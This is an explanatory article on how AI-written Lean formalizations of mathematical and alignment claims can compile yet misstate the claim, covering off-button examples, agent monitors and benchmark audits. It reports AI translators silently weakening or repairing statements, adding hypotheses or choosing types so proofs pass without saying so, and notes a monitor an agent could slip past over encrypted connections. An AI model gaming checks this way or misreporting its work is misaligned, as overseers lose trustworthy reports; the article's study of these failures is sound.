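# Misformalization: when an AI-written formal statement does not say what the alignment claim says

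## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to the reader

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, similar to a programming language, and the program accepts or rejects the proof. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have reviewed. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean is attractive partly because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. AI systems now write proofs faster than anyone can read them, which makes a mechanical check even more attractive. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, hope to have AI state and prove theorems about alignment and have Lean check the proofs.

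The weak point is the translation of an informal claim into a formal statement. The informal claim is the claim as a person states and intends it. The formal statement is a proposition in Lean's language together with every definition it uses. Translation of this kind by an AI is called autoformalization. The formal statement is faithful if it means what the informal claim means. If Lean accepts it as well formed but its meaning differs, it is a misformalization, and a correct proof of it leaves the informal claim as uncertain as before.

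### Statements, proofs and the kernel

The idea of a formal proof is about a hundred years old. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) gives David Hilbert's version, in which a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each entry Aᵢ is either an axiom, which the system takes as given, or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the implication "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A statement is provable if some such list ends with it. Checking a list takes no insight, although finding one can take centuries.

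Lean stores a proof as a single expression, called a proof term, instead of a list, but the work is divided the same way. A small core program, the kernel, checks proof terms and does nothing else, according to the Lean Language Reference. People and AI systems rarely write these terms by hand. They call tactics, helper programs that search for the next steps and assemble the term. A tactic can have bugs and an AI can be careless or dishonest, but the kernel checks the finished term, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it.

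When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in everything the file imports, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. Lean's logic has three standard axioms. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, one allows an element to be chosen from any nonempty type, and one governs the construction of quotients. A command prints the axioms behind any theorem, and any others it lists are worth questioning. These can include `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and anything a user has declared as an axiom. For example, an author can declare as an axiom that a certain training method yields aligned models, then derive theorems that hold only if the axiom does.

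Definitions are easier to overlook because they never appear on that list. A definition attaches a name to an expression without asserting anything, so Lean checks only that the expression is well formed. If an author defines "aligned" as a property that every system has, the code compiles, and every later theorem about "aligned" systems is about that property, whatever the word means in English.

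Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, gives a compact example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers: if n is at least 3, no such a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard's Lean version, slightly rearranged, compiles once Mathlib is loaded:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
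```

The second line ranges over all natural numbers a, b, c and n, which in Lean include 0. When a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it.

As Buzzard points out, no proof of the faulty version can compile, so anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover the mistake. An AI could still prove the negation in a line or two, and a careless reader might then report that Lean had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. Other mistakes make the formal statement easier to prove than the original claim, and then the proof compiles and Lean reports no error.

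An internal Anthropic model has now produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard discussed in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The code is 13 million lines long, but nobody needs to read all of it to believe the result, because Lean's kernel checks the proof. Somebody still has to read the statement. That is a short job for Fermat's Last Theorem, but for some theorems the definitions alone fill thousands of lines.

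### Three gaps between an accepted proof and a safe system

Suppose an AI writes a theorem meant to show that a system is safe, and Lean accepts the proof. The system may still be unsafe for one of three reasons.

The checker may be unsound. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that made it possible to prove false statements (release notes for *Lean 4.32.2*, Lean Language Reference, 2026).

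The most important gap here is that the formal statement may be unfaithful to the claim, and better proof-checking software does not close it. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended. The manual's strictest procedure compares a submitted proof with a statement that a trusted person wrote beforehand, and checks the proof with several independently written kernels. The manual still lists human error in that trusted statement as an unsolved issue.

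Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, a faithful formal statement already exists and the AI only has to prove it. If the code compiles with no placeholder and no extra axiom, the statement is proved. In the second, the AI must translate a whole text, including its definitions and statements. Code that passes the same check is then poor evidence of a faithful translation, because the AI can make it pass by changing the meaning. They argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, and harder than any problem at a fixed level of the standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. They find that the Lean proof does not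 correspond to the written one.

A mismatch between two proofs is less serious than a mismatch between two statements. If the formal statement is faithful and the kernel accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true even if the paper's argument is broken. The hardness result concerns a general method that must succeed on every text, so it should not discourage a reader too much. Someone judging an alignment theorem has only one text and can often ask its author what a sentence meant.

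In the remaining case, the theorem is faithful but its assumptions fail in the real system. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) give a clear example in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, which covers AI agents that probe websites for security holes on a client's behalf. A contract specifies which targets the agent may touch, which actions it may take, how much of each resource it may use, and where it may send its findings. A monitor stands between the agent and the outside world and lets an action through only if the contract permits it, given what has already happened.

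The main theorem, checked in Lean, is that for any finite sequence of actions an agent might propose, the actions that the monitor lets through satisfy the contract. The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence. An empty record satisfies any contract. At each later step, the monitor either refuses the next action, which leaves the record unchanged, or admits it because it passed the check. The proof uses no property of the agent, so the theorem also applies to an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

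The theorem applies to a real deployment only if every relevant action passes through the monitor. David and colleagues break this assumption down into obligations that they expressly leave outside Lean. The monitor must receive a correct description of each action before it happens and be able to stop the action. The description must also include every disclosure of data that the operator wants to control. For example, a contract might permit only the web requests GET and HEAD, which fetch information. An operating-system monitor cannot detect which kind of request an encrypted connection carries, so it cannot enforce that clause. The agent could submit a form through such a connection, and the theorem would still be true.

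The paper itself distinguishes "kernel-checked derivation" from "model-to-deployment transfer" and lists what a user must trust: the Lean kernel, the correctness of the encoded definitions, and the declared external assumptions. These items correspond one to one with the three gaps.

Faithfulness also comes up in their paper, in a practical form. A client's letter authorizes tests on all subdomains of example.com. Whoever writes the contract must decide whether that includes a subdomain whose address record points to another company's servers. If they decide wrongly, the monitor will enforce the wrong contract without error.

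A smaller example is one of their Lean-checked propositions, which states that if a finite record of actions violates the contract, then some initial segment of the record already violates it. As printed, this holds for any rule, because a record counts as an initial segment of itself. It sounds like the classical notion of a safety property, a rule that a monitor can enforce because every violation shows up at some definite moment. David and colleagues note that their proposition is weaker than the version for infinite records, which they do not claim. Someone who heard only that Lean had confirmed a safety property would believe that the kernel had checked more than it did.

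### Why alignment researchers want checked theorems from AI

People wanted to prove AI systems safe before the current wave of AI mathematics. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building powerful AI that provably satisfies requirements specified by humans, with AI doing much of the verification. They called this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled general AI. Humans still have to supply the requirements, because a proof can only show that a system meets them.

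A narrower argument for proof checking is that it lets people use answers from an AI they don't trust. The operators of a very capable but untrusted system could let it output only proofs of theorems they fixed in advance. A checker examines each proof and reports only whether it accepts the proof, which the operators then destroy unread. The system has almost no room to persuade or mislead anyone, and if the checker is sound, an accepted theorem is true even if the system is hostile.

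The standard objection is that such a box would be of little use, because people who work on the theory of alignment rarely have a precise theorem waiting for a proof and spend most of their effort finding the right thing to prove. Letting the system propose theorems and definitions as well would make it far more useful, but people would then have to judge material chosen by an untrusted system, and the original reason for not needing to trust it would be gone. An AI-written formalization of an alignment claim puts its reader at least partly in this position, because the proof assistant checks the proof but the reader has to judge the statement.

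Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, is the largest effort so far to automate this kind of theory. Resolution announced that it has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs. Its founders reason that theory permits more automation. They say automated research produces many results, some of them worthless, and is limited mainly by the ability to filter real progress from apparent progress. They consider a proof a good filter, and think even a rough sketch of one is worth hundreds of experiments. They add that theoretical work offers more sources of ground truth than raising a score on an empirical measure.

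The same founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that current models lack the judgment of the best human researchers. They expect their theories to be toy versions of the real thing, so a further experiment could always add something to a formal proof. Some of the guarantees they seek hold only in the limit of enough training time and data, under assumptions that real training may not strictly meet. So Resolution openly expects trouble with assumptions, and its remark about definitions suggests trouble with faithfulness too. Its plan also relies on informal mathematics by AI, where not even the derivations are checked by a kernel. Adding Lean would get the derivations checked, but it would not show whether the definitions are well chosen.

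A much smaller project has already tried combining AI research with Lean. Karthik Viswanathan described a four-month pilot, from August to November 2026, in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects. He argues that every proof should have to pass the Lean kernel because long AI derivations accumulate subtle errors that human readers miss. He cites Resolution's case for theory and offers the pilot as cheap evidence for bets as large as Resolution's. The project had raised a little under $20,000. Viswanathan thought it would most likely fail because the problem was too hard for current systems.

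It did not, at least for the opening question. The pilot belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It concerns attention heads, the components of a language model that gather information from different positions in the input by taking a weighted average. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked how many heads a single layer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits.

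On inputs made of bits, one head contributes a fraction, (A·x + b)/(C·x + d), to the final score, and the denominator is always positive. A layer with H heads adds up H such fractions and a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Multiplying the total by all the denominators keeps its sign and gives a polynomial of degree at most H. A function therefore needs at least as many heads as the lowest degree of any polynomial that is above zero exactly when the answer is yes. This bound is exact for functions that depend only on how many of the n input bits are 1, and the number of heads needed equals the number of times the answer changes as that count rises from 0 to n. Parity, which asks whether the count is odd, changes at every step and needs n heads. The bound is not exact for every function. For one function of ten bits, a polynomial of degree 2 suffices but two heads do not.

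OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main theorems in about nine and a half hours, with no human input after the prompt, and wrote a first Lean formalization in another 22 minutes. The ten-bit example came from a separate search that the authors started and steered. Lean has checked all the results, but people worked on what the statements mean. They put considerable effort into specifying the question beforehand, and afterwards a Lean expert compared each formal statement with the prose claim, in a field where the definitions are fairly crisp.

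Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) also proved, in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, that parity on n bits needs exactly n heads. This agreement between two groups makes an error in the definitions less likely, but it doesn't bring the result closer to real models. The pilot's theorems cover one layer of attention with exact real numbers, unlimited width and none of the other parts of a language model, and Viswanathan and colleagues state that the theorems establish no safety guarantee for deployed systems.

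The sentence "parity needs n heads" accurately describes three theorems about different models. In the pilot, the model represents each input position by adding a vector for the bit to a vector for its place in the sequence. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues allows any vector for each pair of bit and place, so it rules out more models. Concurrent work by Daniel Hsu and Mingyue Xu leaves out information about place. A reader has to check the definition of the model to find out which models each theorem covers.

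## How a formal statement can compile and still be wrong

The extreme value theorem is a standard result of calculus: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, write the theorem in Lean in three ways. Here they are in ordinary notation, where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", → means "implies", and f is continuous on a compact set K:

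```
faithful:             K nonempty → ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)
"nonempty" missing:   ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)
quantifiers swapped:  K nonempty → ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

All three statements compile. Without "nonempty" the statement is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no x. With the quantifiers swapped, x may depend on y, so choosing x = y makes the statement true for every function on every set, continuous or not, and it does not establish that a maximum exists.

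The false version, like Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, has no proof, but the swapped version has a one-line proof, which Lean accepts just as it would accept a proof of the real theorem.

The English sentence omits the word "nonempty" too. Mathematicians take that condition for granted, so a literal translation is unfaithful here. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of problems stated in Lean and hosted by Google DeepMind, classes such cases as implicit conventions, separate from mistakes in translation and mistakes in the source text.

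### Effects on the claim

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 2,000 faulty translations and sorted the errors into 28 categories by cause and position. Someone with a checked theorem needs to know only how far the proof supports the informal claim, which depends on how the formal statement relates to that claim.

A wrong formal statement can be false even though the claim is true, and then it has no proof. It can be weaker than the claim, so that the claim implies it but it does not imply the claim, and proving it leaves the claim open. It can be stronger than the claim but still true, and then proving it also proves the claim. Or it can be about something else, so that neither implies the other.

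The effect of an error depends on where it occurs in the statement. Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger because it then covers more cases, and often the stronger theorem is false. Adding a hypothesis or claiming less in the conclusion makes the theorem weaker. A definition that is too narrow weakens a theorem when it is used as a hypothesis and strengthens it when used as a conclusion.

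In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems using a rougher rule, under which omitting something makes a statement weaker and mistranslating something makes it unprovable or different. The rule works for conclusions. For example, one Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality occurs, but a common Lean version contains only the inequality, so it is weaker.

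A formal statement can compile and still be wrong because it leaves out a hypothesis. One problem takes 997 points in the plane and asks for a proof that the segments between them have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement is false.

In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a dropped hypothesis, the formal statement is stronger than the original and still true. The original is a textbook exercise that takes a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V and asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that the result can then fail, but it still holds, because the axiom of choice, which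 Lean includes, implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space will do as U. Anyone who proves the Lean version has therefore done the exercise too.

### An off-button claim and its wrong versions

An unfamiliar claim about an AI system offers fewer clues than a famous theorem. One invented example is the claim that in every reachable state, if the operator presses the button, the agent halts within k steps. The designers fix k in advance, say at 5.

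To state this formally, picture a system that moves from state to state and always has at least one possible next state. A run is a sequence of states in which each can follow the one before. A state is reachable if some run leads to it from the initial state. HaltsWithin(s, k) means that every run starting in s contains a state, at most k steps later, in which the agent has halted. (The English doesn't settle whether the agent must then stay halted. Here it may restart.) A faithful statement is:

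```
∀ s, Reachable(s) → Pressed(s) → HaltsWithin(s, k)
```

Suppose the translator drops the first hypothesis:

```
∀ s, Pressed(s) → HaltsWithin(s, k)
```

The formal statement covers states that never occur, such as one in which the shutdown routine has vanished from the agent's memory. If the statement is true, the original claim follows. But it is more likely to be false than the original claim, and disproving it would not show that the real agent ever ignores the button.

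The number k invites two different mistakes. In the first, the translator never fixes its value and makes it a variable of the theorem:

```
∀ k, ∀ s, Reachable(s) → Pressed(s) → HaltsWithin(s, k)
```

The statement must now hold for every k, including 0, so the agent must already have halted in the state where the operator presses the button. Almost no agent does that. Lean can also introduce this kind of error automatically. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that a default setting turns undeclared symbols into hidden parameters, and they recommend switching it off for AI-written statements.

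In the second mistake, k comes too late:

```
∀ s, Reachable(s) → Pressed(s) → ∃ k, HaltsWithin(s, k)
```

Each state may now have its own k. An agent that takes five steps to halt after an hour of operation and five million after a day satisfies this, provided that it halts eventually. This is the same kind of swap as in the extreme value theorem, but it is harder to recognise because the result is still a nontrivial guarantee, only weaker than the one the designers claimed. If the system has finitely many reachable states, the largest of the individual values works for all of them, but it may be far larger than 5.

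The next error leaves the theorem exactly as it should be and changes a definition:

```
Reachable(s) := (s is the initial state)
```

A correct definition of reachability has two clauses: the initial state is reachable, and any state that can follow a reachable state is reachable. Here the second clause is missing, so the theorem covers only a button press at start-up. An agent that ignores the button from its first move onwards satisfies it. A reader who checks the theorem but not its definitions will find nothing wrong.

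The hypotheses may also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the model includes every move the agent can make but no move by which the operator presses the button. Pressed(s) is then false in every reachable state, and the faithful-looking statement holds for every agent, even one built to resist shutdown. Logicians call such a statement vacuous. This error seems especially likely in alignment work, because an author focused on the agent can easily forget to model the people around it.

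CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, included a vacuous statement. The problem concerns an infinite word with minimal period N, which means that shifting the word by N places leaves it unchanged and no smaller positive shift does. The Lean version required that no natural number below N be a period, including zero. But zero is always a period, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word could satisfy the hypotheses, so any conclusion followed from them. The maintainers have since corrected the statement.

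Added hypotheses can do similar damage less visibly:

```
∀ s, Reachable(s) → Compliant(s) → Pressed(s) → HaltsWithin(s, k)
```

If the file defines Compliant(s) to mean that the agent in state s halts within k steps of a press, the theorem assumes what it was supposed to prove. A non-circular extra assumption, such as working hardware, also weakens the theorem, but it may be acceptable if the author states it.

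Reversing an implication gives a statement about something else:

```
∀ s, Reachable(s) → HaltsWithin(s, k) → Pressed(s)
```

This statement means that the agent halts only when someone has pressed the button. An agent that never halts satisfies it, but an obedient agent that also stops by itself when its work is done violates it. A milder form of the error appears in *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), for which two Lean experts reviewed 100 AI-written statements. The prose has "if and only if", but the Lean version keeps only one direction.

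Number types cause the last error in this series. Suppose the translator works with step numbers along a run from the initial state. If the operator presses the button at step p, the agent should halt at some step h that is between 0 and k steps later:

```
∀ p, Pressed at step p → ∃ h, Halted at step h ∧ 0 ≤ h − p ∧ h − p ≤ k
```

With ordinary integers, the formula 0 ≤ h − p ∧ h − p ≤ k, where ∧ means "and", correctly says that the agent halts at a step h that is no earlier than the button press at step p and at most k steps after it. But step numbers are naturally of Lean's type ℕ, the natural numbers, which has no negative values, so Lean rounds any negative difference up to 0. The condition 0 ≤ h − p, which should exclude halts before the press, is then always true. Suppose an agent halted at step 3, restarted, and ignored a press at step 10. The formula still holds with h = 3, because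 3 − 10 counts as 0. Worse, if the agent is off at step 0, before anyone has started it, then h = 0 satisfies the formula for every later press, and the agent never has to obey one. Writing p ≤ h and h ≤ p + k avoids the problem.

Truncated subtraction can also make a true statement false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in a problem about the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The claim is that N contains all of M and more. For b = 1, 2 and 3, the formula for N gives 2, 1 and 2. In Lean's natural numbers it gives 5 each time, because b² − 4b becomes 0. The number 2 is then in M but not in N, so the claim fails.

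Lean has similar conventions for other cases where an operation has no natural value. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative real number. These conventions simplify formal work and are harmless when the author knows about them. The instructions for the translation system *AIProver* (2026) list wrong number types as one of three mistakes that cause most of its failures. Wang and colleagues point out that Lean's tools for converting between number types help with proofs but cannot repair a statement that is already wrong.

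### Silent correction

Sometimes the informal claim is itself false or incomplete, and the AI repairs it during translation without saying so. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction, and defines it for single steps of an argument as an invalid step that becomes a true formal statement. It uses the term error induction for the opposite failure, in which a valid step becomes a false statement.

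A translation can avoid both failures and still be useless. Cornish and colleagues imagine a translator that turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. They call the remaining failures semantic drift.

Cornish and colleagues' main example comes from Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. They changed one number in a valid step, from 45 to 51, which made the step false. The step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, which is possible if x is a real number but not if it is a natural number. Kimina correctly declared x to be real when translating the original step. When translating the altered one, it declared x to be natural, so the assumption could never hold and the formal version of the false step was vacuously true. Models trained specially for translation did this more often than general-purpose ones. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of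 training that rewards provable output.

A simple procedure can lead an AI to correct a wrong proof while translating it into Lean. In the loop that Bastounis and colleagues describe, the AI revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and no step compares the result with the original argument. They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

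An AI can repair a statement in the same way. Suppose the designers claim that their agent always halts within five steps, but during a software update it needs eight. The AI tries to prove the claim, fails, and adds the hypothesis that no update is in progress. Lean accepts the new theorem. The designers still believe the original claim, although the AI's first proof failed because the claim does not hold during updates.

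A good translator should add "nonempty" to the extreme value theorem, because every mathematician would read that condition into the sentence. The update exception is also an added condition, but it changes what the designers claimed, so they need to be told about it. An AI cannot always tell which kind of addition it is making, so it is safest to report every addition and let the author decide.

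Developers already try to prevent silent correction through instructions. The system prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" and forbids the model from weakening a claim or adding hypotheses to complete a proof.

A translation system can correct mistakes even when it is designed to preserve them. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and reports the results in prose. It was meant to preserve mistakes so that students could see them, but it still corrected some, typically small slips such as a missing transpose in a matrix product. The system displayed its reading of each step, and in 11 rounds of revision students found their mistake by noticing that this reading differed from what they had written.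 In three other cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the system had proved the altered step and put a green mark beside it.

### Names and comments

Lean discards comments before the kernel checks a proof, and the names of definitions don't affect the check. If someone replaced "Halted" with "Purple" throughout a file, the same proofs would still pass. But people read the name and the comment first, and learn from them what the author meant the code to do.

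The *Formal Conjectures* collection once had a definition called HasOddCoeffs, with a comment explaining that all coefficients of the polynomial are odd. The code required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. A polynomial's coefficients above its degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Any theorem that assumed HasOddCoeffs would have been vacuously true. The corrected code checks coefficients only up to the degree. The name and comment did not need to change because they already described the intended definition.

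A correct definition from a trusted library can also have a misleading name. Another problem in the collection asks about dividing a group into non-overlapping pieces of different sizes. The formal version used Mathlib's Partition. When applied to subgroups, Partition requires only that the pieces together generate the group, whereas the problem requires every element to lie in one of the pieces.

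The risk is greater with words such as "safe" and "aligned", which have no standard mathematical definition for a reader to compare with the code. Any of the faulty off-button statements could have the name agent_obeys_button and a comment repeating the designers' claim word for word. If an AI wrote both the code and the comment, the comment is not independent evidence about the code.

Readers who don't know Lean have little besides the comments to go on. Guo and colleagues gave 23 students a five-minute introduction to Lean's syntax and showed them the code behind one of their own proof steps. Twenty learned nothing they needed from the code, and one of them said they could read mostly just the comments. The other three found the comments useful. One learned from them that Lean had verified a step only because both sides came to 0, not for the reason the student had in mind. That comment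 was accurate, but Lean does not check whether comments match the code.

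## How often formal statements in benchmarks are wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. Benchmarks for theorem proving pair each problem in English with a Lean statement, and a system scores a point when Lean accepts its proof of that statement. Researchers have audited several of these benchmarks and reported that between under 5% and 60% of the statements are faulty. The benchmarks differ greatly in quality, but auditors also disagree about what counts as a fault.

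### miniF2F

miniF2F contains 488 problems from textbooks and competitions, among them the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Half are for testing and half for validation. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, asked how an AI system would do if it sat these competitions unaided. It would have to read each problem in English, translate it into Lean and prove the translation, and it would get credit only if the theorem matched the original competition problem. Their pipeline of existing models scored about 36%. Earlier papers had reported 97% for translation alone and 69% for proving alone.

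If the two steps succeeded independently at those rates, the pipeline would solve about 67% of the problems (0.97 × 0.69). Part of the shortfall comes from the 97%, which is an AI judge's score for the translation model Herald. When Lean experts read Herald's first compiling translation of each problem, they accepted 66%.

The rest comes from miniF2F itself. One pipeline paired Kimina's translation model with Kimina's prover on the 244 test problems. Experts accepted 90.6% of the translations, and the prover could prove 65.2% of the Lean statements supplied with the benchmark. Multiplying the two gives 59%, close to the 60.2% of problems for which Lean accepted the pipeline's proofs. But the pipeline proved what the competition had asked for only 35.2% of the problems. The experts had already compared the translations with miniF2F's English text, so the missing 25 points seem to come mostly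 from problems where that text was easier than the original. For example, the 1997 IMO asked contestants to find all pairs of positive integers x and y such that x^(y²) = y^x. miniF2F's text lists the three pairs, so only a proof that there are no others is needed.

Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies between the English and Lean versions of more than half the problems, and they changed over 300 Lean statements. One error involves cube roots of a real number r:

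```
original:    r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 → r³ + 1/r³ = 5778
corrected:   0 ≤ r → r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 → r³ + 1/r³ = 5778
```

At school the cube root of −8 is −2. Mathlib's power function for real numbers gives 1, because it takes the real part of a complex cube root. Under that convention some negative values of r satisfy the hypothesis but not the conclusion, so the original statement is false. Adding 0 ≤ r costs nothing, since no negative r satisfies the equation with school cube roots. (The corrected benchmark defines the school cube root instead, which has the same effect.)

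Another problem asks for the maximum of an expression in three non-negative integers whose sum is 12:

```
original:    a + m + c = 12 → a·m·c + a·m + m·c + a·c ≤ 112
corrected:   112 is the largest value of a·m·c + a·m + m·c + a·c
             when a + m + c = 12
```

The original formal statement is true but too weak. It gives 112 as an upper bound without requiring a proof that any a, m and c reach it, so it would still be provable with 1,000 in place of 112. The corrected Lean version also restores the five multiple-choice answers, so a prover has to identify 112 as the correct one.

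Some of the changes were to statements that already had the right meaning. One problem asks for the distance between the two points where the parabola y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean statement names the points' coordinates a, b, c and d, assumes that both points lie on both curves, and concludes that the distance is √10. Ospanov and colleagues class this as excessively simplified because the setup includes some of the solver's work, and their replacement defines the curves as sets of points. The simplification matters in a contest, but someone who only wants to know whether the distance is √10 could rely on either version. "More than half" therefore overstates how often miniF2F's Lean statements support the wrong conclusion.

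The corrected benchmark comes in two versions. In v2s the English and Lean texts agree but still give away many answers, while v2c restores the competition tasks, so that the system must find the answer as well as prove it. With Goedel-V2, the strongest prover in the comparison, the scores on the test problems are:

| | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-V2 on the supplied Lean statements | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
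| Kimina's translator and Goedel-V2, with credit only for the intended problem | 49.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% |

The prover's own score falls because many statements became harder. This outweighs the gain from repairing 16 unprovable statements, 13 of them in the test half, of which Goedel-V2 could then prove eight. The pipeline's score rises because the English text, the Lean statement and the intended problem now agree. Some of that rise comes from a change in what counts as a match, since a proof that uses an answer printed in the v2s text is no longer a mismatch. The paper's abstract gives a larger rise, from 40% to 70%, but those figures appear to come from two different provers.

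Even the corrected version has at least one mismatch as printed. In a question about logarithms, the English options range from 0 to log₂ 5 (about 2.3), but the Lean options are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The right answer, 2, is on both lists, so proving the Lean statement would not reveal the mismatch.

Other audits of miniF2F found much lower rates. *ReForm* (2025) reports that experts found semantic errors in 16.4% of the benchmark's Lean statements. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, used an automatic similarity score to compare each problem's wording with its Lean statement, and found a mismatch rate of 15.2% among the test problems that one system had proved. The two audits may have flagged different statements, and the similarity score is weak evidence about any single statement. Yang and colleagues also audited 635 proofs from two provers. None contained a placeholder, and all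 passed, although eleven relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Readers of a miniF2F score also need to know which version of the benchmark it refers to. A separate Lean 4 fork, *MiniF2F*, removes all known false statements and strengthens many weak ones, and the scores for Google DeepMind's proof system AlphaProof come from that fork. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list several more versions and observe that papers often don't say which one they used.

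### ProofNet

ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate textbook exercises with Lean statements written by people, has a higher error rate than miniF2F. *ReForm* found semantic errors in 38.5% of its statements. A later audit, *Ground False* (ICML 2026), combined attempts to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, an AI judge of faithfulness, and human review. Of 367 statements, it found 104 (28%) that were false and another 100 (27%) that were unfaithful but not false, for a total of 204 (56%).

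This result is more reliable for false statements than for true statements judged unfaithful. A textbook exercise asks for a proof of something true, so a false Lean version must differ from the exercise unless the book is wrong. Deciding that a true statement is unfaithful takes more judgment, and *Ground False* describes such judgments as subjective.

A theorem prover cannot prove a false statement, so these errors cap scores on the 367 statements at 72%. The cap makes differences between strong provers hard to see.

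The bias is less obvious for translation systems. Many tests of translation count an AI's Lean statement as correct if it is logically equivalent to the benchmark's reference statement. When the reference is unfaithful, a faithful translation fails. Suppose one system translates 90% of exercises faithfully and another 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated to those in ProofNet. Only 44% of ProofNet's references are faithful, so the systems would score about 40% and 27%, and the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 13. A system can also gain points by making the same mistake as the reference. The weaker system makes more mistakes, so it has more chances to do this, which would shrink the gap further.

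On six other benchmarks, the same procedure gave rates of unfaithful statements from 4.8% to 60.0%. *Ground False* attributes most of this spread to how carefully people compiled each benchmark. An average over benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide to whether a new formal statement, produced by a different process, is faithful.

### What 4,833 findings means

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that detect warning signs in Lean code and ran them on five benchmarks, including miniF2F and ProofNet. They report 4,833 findings, but this is not the number of wrong statements.

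In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0. For each division, a checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and it reports a finding if it fails. The divisor may still be nonzero for a reason the checker missed, or the zero case may not affect the claim. On ProverBench, one of the five benchmarks, an AI model that looked for such reasons dismissed 35% of the findings. Division by zero accounts for 1,518 of the total and subtraction of natural numbers for 796.

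The 4,833 findings cover 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, which have 10,318 entries in total. Seven of the 13 are versions of miniF2F. The same problem can appear several times, and a single statement can produce more than one finding.

The checkers produced machine-verifiable proof of a defect for 398 findings. Half of these, 199, come from one checker on one benchmark, ProverBench, and concern axioms or placeholders used where a proof should be. This is a serious fault in a test of provers, since a system could cite the axiom instead of proving anything, but it does not show that the Lean statement differs from the English one. Across all versions, 79 findings include explicit values that make the statement false.

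The certified number is also far below the number of wrong statements. On the original ProofNet, these checkers certified five defects. *Ground False* found 104 false statements in nearly the same set, although the two groups may have used different Lean versions of it. Automatic search finds a counterexample when small values provide one, but ProofNet's exercises are often about groups, topological spaces and other objects for which trying small numbers doesn't help.

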